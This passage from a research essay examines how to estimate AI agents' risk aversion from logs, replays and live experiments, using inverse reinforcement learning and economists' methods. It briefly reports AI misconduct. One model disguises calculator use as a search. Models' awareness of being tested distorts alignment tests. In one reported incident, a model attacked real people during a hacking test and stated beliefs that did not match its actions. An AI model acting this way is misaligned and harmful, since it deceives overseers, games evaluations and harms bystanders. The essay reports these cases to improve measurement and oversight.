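Even if the agent makes no mistakes apart from random error, its behavior may contain too little information to determine its rewards and beliefs. Rawat and Rust calculate that with 10 situations and 3 actions, a policy consists of 20 independent probabilities, while the agent's rewards, its beliefs about what each action leads to and its discount rate add up to 321 numbers. Of these, 300 are beliefs, so economists usually assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, as they do for insurance customers. Sometimes they can assume what the rewards are instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes a player only wants to win the game, and uses the direction of the serves to estimate the player's beliefs about the chances of winning.

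Correct beliefs are still not enough to identify the rewards. The following change to a reward function never alters the agent's behavior:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and β the discount factor. The function h can attach any number to each situation. The agent in effect receives that number when it enters a situation and loses it when it leaves, so the differences in value between plans stay the same. But the expected value E is calculated from the current odds, and if those change, R and R′ can predict different behavior. A researcher who had picked the wrong one would find out only then.

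Several results show that observing an agent in different environments helps recover its rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that a researcher who can freely choose what each action leads to needs only a small number of experiments to recover the rewards as fully as theory allows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments can be enough to recover the rewards up to a constant, if the environments differ in the right way and the agent's randomness follows the assumed form. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether the environments differ enough. However, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that extra environments need not help if the agent makes systematic mistakes.

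*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) notes that identification becomes harder when the researcher must estimate risk aversion along with the agent's goals. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore assume that the researcher knows the reward, which could be money, and ask what can be learned about the utility function. They find that behavior in one environment usually fits many utility functions, and give cases in which two of these predict completely different choices once the odds or payments change. They prove that the function is unique if the researcher sees the agent's best choices under every possible combination of odds and payments, which no log could contain. They also show that utility has no effect on behavior when nothing is uncertain, so even a long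 log of tasks with predictable results contains no information about r.

Including risk aversion in a model can still improve its predictions. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) inferred driving styles ranging from risk-neutral to highly risk-averse. Its risk-sensitive model described participants' behavior better than a risk-neutral model did, especially where a collision was possible.

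These theorems require the environment to vary while the agent's goals stay fixed. Deployment logs cover many environments, but when an agent moves from booking flights to trading, its user, instructions, permissions and perhaps its model change too. A researcher who ignores these changes will still get an estimate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models of behavior are wrong in most applications, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still produces a well-defined reward, which need not be the agent's own.

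*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models and reports a distribution of possible reward functions instead of a single one. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates. It shows uncertainty that a single estimate would omit, but only the uncertainty that the model of behavior allows for. If every reward function is inferred on the assumption that the agent judges the odds correctly, the distribution will not reveal overconfidence.

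Knowing the agent's goal would not solve the problem either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a medical example in which an AI chooses between two treatments and wants only the best average result. Its beliefs about the effects of both treatments are correct for every patient in the data. It then treats patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Under one set of beliefs that fits all the data, treatment A works for 20% of these patients and treatment B for 80%. Under another that fits equally well, A works for 80% and B for 40%. Even an unlimited number of the original cases would not show which treatment the AI will choose for the new patients.

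Like Manski, Bellot and colleagues calculate the range of possible answers. Sometimes the range is narrow enough to rule out a choice, which is more likely when the new situation resembles one that was common in the data. An agent's past behavior is least informative in rare and dangerous situations, where a principal would most want to know its attitude to risk.

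## Which field methods transfer, and what data they would need

A researcher can return an AI agent to a situation in its log, change one detail, and see what it does, which is impossible with a household. This technique, called replay, makes some of the economists' methods more useful for agents than for people, though few of them work on an ordinary log.

The table gives a verdict on seven methods. Researchers have tried known-odds menus and belief questions on AI models, though not to estimate r from logs. Nobody seems to have tried the other five on agents, so the verdicts on those five are inferences from each method's assumptions.

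| Method | Main assumption | Do ordinary logs meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint estimation of risk and risk aversion | The chooser knows its own risk | No, agents misjudge their chances | Needs measured beliefs |
| Known-odds settings | The chooser knows and accepts the odds | Rarely | Good for experiments, seldom possible with logs |
| Choice-set bounds | The full menu is known, and the chooser considers some minimum number of options | Sometimes, if the task has a fixed list | Transfers, but gives wide ranges |
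| Modeled consideration | Prices vary for reasons unrelated to preferences, and attention follows a set pattern | Rarely | Transfers if the researcher sets the prices |
| Compound-bet tests | The chooser combines chances in a known way | No | Possible in replay, but weak |
| Forced against passive choices | Only the need to choose differs between the two cases | Rarely | Transfers well to replay |
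| Belief surveys | The stated probability is the one behind the choice | No, most logs contain no probabilities | Useful if checked against behavior |

### What carries over from people

Cohen and Einav estimated drivers' accident risk from their claims, then assumed that the drivers knew it. The same estimation would work for an agent whose log records every lost file and restored backup, but the assumption is harder to justify. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 hard programming tasks, and another copy of each model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewers' average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded 35% of the time, and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded 22% of the time. These models are about a year old, but the result makes it unsafe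 to assume that an agent knows its own success rate.

Suppose that submitting a piece of code earns $100 if it works and costs $100 if it doesn't. A researcher who assumed that GPT-5.2-Codex knew its true success rate of 35% would conclude from a submission that its risk aversion, r, was below −0.0062, which is a strong taste for risk. But if the model believed its success rate was 73%, the submission shows only that r is below 0.0099, so the model could be quite cautious.

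Joint estimation also assumes that protection doesn't change behavior, but an agent might work less carefully once it has a backup. Replay has an advantage over insurance records here, because the researcher can start two copies of the agent from the same point, one with a backup already made and one without, and count the dangerous commands each one runs.

Known odds are easy to add to a replay. A note in the prompt might tell the agent that 2% of similar jobs have destroyed files. However, a model that sees exact odds may treat the decision as arithmetic, as many did in Fish and colleagues' small lotteries. The experiment would then measure how the agent behaves when it is given the odds, but most of its real decisions come without them.

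Choice-set bounds need a complete menu of options, which a flight search provides but a command line doesn't. The researcher also has to justify an assumed minimum number of options considered, and an agent's log may contain better evidence for this than an insurer's records do. If the agent compares two fares in its reasoning before it books, it probably considered at least those two. Such comparisons come close to the direct measurements of people's choice sets that Barseghyan and colleagues call for, though an agent could write one after it has effectively decided.

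Modeling which options the chooser considers works best when each option's price varies separately. Such variation is rare in insurance, but a researcher who controls what the agent sees can easily arrange it. Barseghyan and colleagues show that, with this variation, the prices need not cover every possible level of risk aversion. In another version of the model, the chooser always considers one default option, and the default's price may affect whether the chooser considers anything else. This version could suit coding agents, whose default is usually to continue the task.

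A replay could also imitate the racetrack bets that depend on two horses. Suppose the agent reads in a note that the files will be lost only if a drive fails, which has a 20% chance, and a second copy then fails too, which has a 10% chance. The combined chance is 2%. If the agent's caution comes only from the shape of its utility function, it should give up as much for a backup as it would if the note gave only the 2% figure. An agent that treats 20% as 25% and 10% as 14% will act on a chance of 3.5%, and will give up a different amount unless it also treats a stated 2% as 3.5%. The test is weak because a model may multiply the two numbers correctly and still misjudge dangers without stated probabilities.

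Comparing forced and passive choices is more promising. Some software makes backups unless the agent turns them off. An agent that leaves an $18 backup switched on, to protect $500 of work from a 2% risk, seems to have an r of at least 0.0022, but it may never have looked at the setting. The researcher can replay the job with backups on by default, with backups off by default, and with a question the agent must answer before continuing. Handel had to compare employees in different circumstances to measure inertia, whereas here the model and the job stay the same. The main weakness is that the question draws attention to the danger, so the answer may be more cautious than the agent's usual behavior.

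### Replaying a logged decision

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay at OpenAI using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut conversations off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and used the replies to predict how often that model would misbehave after release. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

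For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as with the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This suggests that replay can detect real differences between models. But the study did not measure risk aversion, and a replay that predicts rude or deceptive replies may not predict how an agent spends money.

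Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of their large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, not from using older conversations. Such differences could also distort a replayed backup decision. If the simulated backup finishes instantly and the real one takes 15 minutes, the agent will look more cautious in the replay than it is in deployment.

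Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees to test replays in which a second model imitated the tools' responses. A third model, shown a real session and a simulated one, initially mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the imitator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A company that wants to replay its agents' decisions therefore has to save much more than a transcript, including the exact model version, because a newer model might decide differently.

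Changing only the price is the simplest experiment. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 17 models that shopped online. The researchers first paired products with equal ratings, then edited the pages so that the prices matched too. The same kind of editing could change only the price of a backup, from $12 to $18. The agent may take a higher price as a sign of a better backup, so the page should describe exactly what the backup covers.

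It is hard to isolate an instruction's effect by comparing users, because people who give different instructions also differ in other ways. In Anthropic's Project Deal, items from people who had told their agents to bargain hard sold for about $6 more, but those people had also asked for higher prices. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the instruction had no statistically significant effect. Replaying a negotiation with the instruction deleted and the asking price unchanged could separate the two effects.

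If a researcher deletes an instruction to be careful after the agent has worked under it for an hour, the agent may continue in the same style because its earlier steps are still in its context. Deleting the instruction from the start avoids this, but the agent might then take a different path and never reach the decision the researcher wanted to compare. In a test that *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes, researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list and ran it again. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs and were largely looking at different pages.

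*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) proposes a partial solution: use a simulator to infer the hidden conditions behind a logged episode, then estimate what a different prompt would have led to under the same conditions. This would keep the files and the state of the drive fixed, but the agent's steps before the decision could still change. A researcher could delete the instruction from the start and, separately, just before the decision, then treat any difference between the results as part of the uncertainty.

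The web agent test also shows a danger in editing menus. Removing an agent's first choice should reveal its second, but in 38% of cases the model responded with a hallucinated choice. Dropping those cases would leave a researcher with only the situations in which the agent was least confused.

### Does the model notice the test?

OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. A model that suspects it is being tested might buy every backup because it expects a grader to approve.

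Replays of real conversations seem to reduce this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it said yes for 5.1% of replays, 5.4% of real conversations, and at least 98.9% of runs in each traditional evaluation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) also describes test scenarios that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real use.

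These results may not hold once a researcher edits the logged situations. Files worth $500 in one replay and $5 million in the next may look suspicious, as may a price that doesn't match any real product. The researcher should also ask the model whether the edited situations look like tests, and drop the edits it flags. Even then, the model might behave differently in an edited situation that it didn't flag.

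If a decision could go either way, 400 replays let the researcher measure how often the agent buys a backup to within about five percentage points, but only for that one job. Four replays of each of 100 jobs would usually reveal more about the agent. Running the model at a higher temperature doesn't help. Buchanan and Foster explain that temperature only rescales how strongly a model responds to differences between options. They also check whether a model treats the same option equally under two labels, which a replay could do by offering two identical backups with different names. If the agent strongly prefers one of them, its other choices probably also reflect how the options are presented.

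### Asking for a probability first

Asking people for a probability can change what they choose next. With an agent, the researcher can avoid this by copying it just before the decision and asking only the copy for a probability. Because models' outputs vary, the copy's judgment may differ from the original's, but the answers of many copies indicate what the original was likely to believe.

To estimate r from backup decisions, the researcher needs to ask the agent for its chance of losing the files if it goes ahead without a backup. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has an agent give a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100 with every action, but the score is meant to predict whether the whole task will eventually succeed. An agent that intends to make a backup should be confident of success, so its score doesn't show how likely it thinks a loss would be without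 one. The study also records a missing score as 50%. That is harmless enough as a neutral default, but it would badly distort an estimate of r, because an agent that really believed it had a 50% chance of losing $500 of work would have to be risk-seeking to turn down a $15 backup.

An agent's estimate of its chance of success depends on when it is asked and how the question is worded. Kaddour and colleagues asked copies of Claude Opus 4.5 for this estimate during each task. The average was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters, and it fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt later succeeded. An estimate from the start of a job may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent believes when it decides whether to make a backup.

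Asking reviewers to look for bugs before giving a probability reduced their overconfidence. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about 12 percentage points for bad code and 11 for good code, so the model became less confident but no better at telling the two apart. In the earlier example of the $100 submission, the new wording would lower the limit on r from 0.0099 to about 0.0045. The researcher can't tell from the answers alone which wording produces an estimate closer to the belief behind the decision.

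A researcher can use an agent's stated probability even if it is wrong, as long as the agent acts on it. If an agent wrongly believes the risk is 5% and acts on that belief, 5% is the number the researcher needs. The stated probability can mislead when the agent acts on a different one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found an extreme case of such a mismatch. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated versions of the incident, it often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A researcher who used only the direct answers would conclude that the model didn't mind the harm, while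 one who used only the reasoning might attribute the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated.

A researcher can test whether an agent's stated probability affects its decision by changing the evidence the agent sees. Suppose an agent says that the chance of losing the files is 2% and will pay up to $15 for a backup. The researcher then adds a line to the log about a recent drive error, and the agent's estimate rises to 3%. If the agent bases its decision on the estimate and has CARA utility, its maximum price should rise to about $22. If the price stays at $15, the agent probably based its decision on something else.

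### Random variation in live use

Replay can't fully reproduce a customer who is waiting or a budget that is running out, so some experiments must be run in live use. Companies already run large ones. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes an experiment on 100 shopping sites from May to September 2026. It randomly assigned visitors to a specially trained sales agent called Javo, an agent based on a leading general model, or no agent. On 20 of the sites, visitors could also be assigned to human staff. Both agents had the same chat window, product data and rules about quoting prices.

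If a router sends the riskiest jobs to the most trusted model, differences in behavior may reflect the jobs rather than the agents. Assigning jobs at random prevents this, but the differences could still come from skill or beliefs instead of risk aversion. In two of Project Deal's four markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less, but skill or beliefs could explain those gaps too.

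The unit that a company randomizes also matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba gave an agentic customer-service system to 302 of 647 workers for 17 days in August 2024. The experiment covered 680,676 chats, but Alibaba randomized workers rather than chats, so the chats are much weaker evidence than 680,676 separate assignments would be. The workers also supervised the system, so any caution in the results would be partly theirs.

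To learn about r, a company would have to randomize the terms of the decision as well as the agent. It could randomly charge an agent's budget $12 for a backup on some jobs and $18 on others. If about half of jobs get a backup, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points in the backup rate would take roughly 1,600 jobs at each price. An agent with memory may remember an earlier price and wait for a lower one, so the company should keep the price fixed for each user or project. Higher prices also put real files at risk, so it would be safer to leave the normal price at $18 and offer random discounts.

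### A backup at $12 or $18

Suppose that the coding agent from the earlier $15 example, which is about to reorganize files worth $500, buys a backup at $12 but not at $18. Solving the same CARA equation with a price of $12 gives the lowest r that fits the agent's choices, and a price of $18 gives the highest:

| Believed chance of loss | Lowest r | Highest r |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0032 | 0.0045 |
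| 2% | 0.0007 | 0.0022 |
| 3% | −0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| 4% | −0.0023 | −0.0004 |

If the researcher knows only that the agent believes the chance is between 1% and 4%, r could be anywhere from −0.0023 to 0.0045. The agent must be risk-averse if it believes the chance is below 2.4% (12/500), and risk-loving if it believes the chance is above 3.6% (18/500).

Trying more prices hardly helps. Even if replays showed that the agent would pay exactly $15, r could still be anything from −0.0013 to 0.0039. Changing the stakes is more informative. The next table takes an agent that would pay $15 to protect files worth $500, and shows what it should pay if the files were worth $1,000 and the chance of losing them were the same:

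| Believed chance of loss | r | Most it would pay to protect $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0039 | $101 |
| 2% | 0.0016 | $47 |
| 3% | 0 | $30 |
| 4% | −0.0013 | $23 |

An agent that will pay $47 seems to have an r of 0.0016 and to act on a chance of 2%, although the researcher can't tell whether it believes 2% or believes some other probability but weights it as 2%. The calculation assumes that r stays the same when the stakes double. In the classroom versions of *Deal or No Deal*, r fell almost in proportion to the prizes. If r halves in the same way for an agent that believes 2%, the agent will pay exactly $30, just like a risk-neutral agent that believes 3%. Researchers who change the stakes therefore still need to measure beliefs.

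For this decision, the three kinds of data would give the following results:

| Data | Result | What r could be |
|---|---|---|
| Passive log | The agent made a backup at the usual price of $15, with an unknown belief between 1% and 4% | −0.0013 or more |
| Log with random prices | The agent buys at $12 but not at $18, with the same unknown belief | −0.0023 to 0.0045 |
| Replay with measured beliefs | The agent buys at $12 but not at $18, and believes 2% | 0.0007 to 0.0022 |

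A passive log shows how often the agent makes backups under its present instructions and prices. That may be enough to predict next month's backups if nothing changes, but if the agent always makes a backup, the log can't set an upper limit on its risk aversion, r.

Randomizing prices shows how much price affects the agent's decisions, which a principal would need to know before changing what it charges, but it doesn't show why price has that effect. Suppose that agents buy the backup on 70% of jobs at $12 and 40% at $18. If they always believe the chance of loss is 2%, their r must be above 0.0022 in 40% of decisions and below 0.0007 in 30%. But risk-neutral agents would buy at the same rates if they believed the chance was above 3.6% on 40% of jobs, between 2.4% and 3.6% on another 30%, and lower on the rest.

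A replay with measured beliefs can establish a range for r in this kind of job, provided that the stated belief drives the choice and the agent gives it the right weight. In this example, the range excludes zero, which implies that the agent is risk-averse, but this result depends on how precisely the agent reports its beliefs. If it answers in whole percentages, 2% could mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. The range for r then widens to between −0.0002 and 0.0032, which includes zero, the value for risk neutrality. For rare losses, the researcher should ask how many cases in 10,000 would end in a loss.

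The live experiment can also check the replay results. If the replays imply that an agent will pay up to about $15 for a backup, it should buy most backups at $12 and few at $18 when the files and the money are real. If the price makes no difference in live use, the agent probably makes backups out of habit, and the r estimated from the replays won't predict its behavior there.
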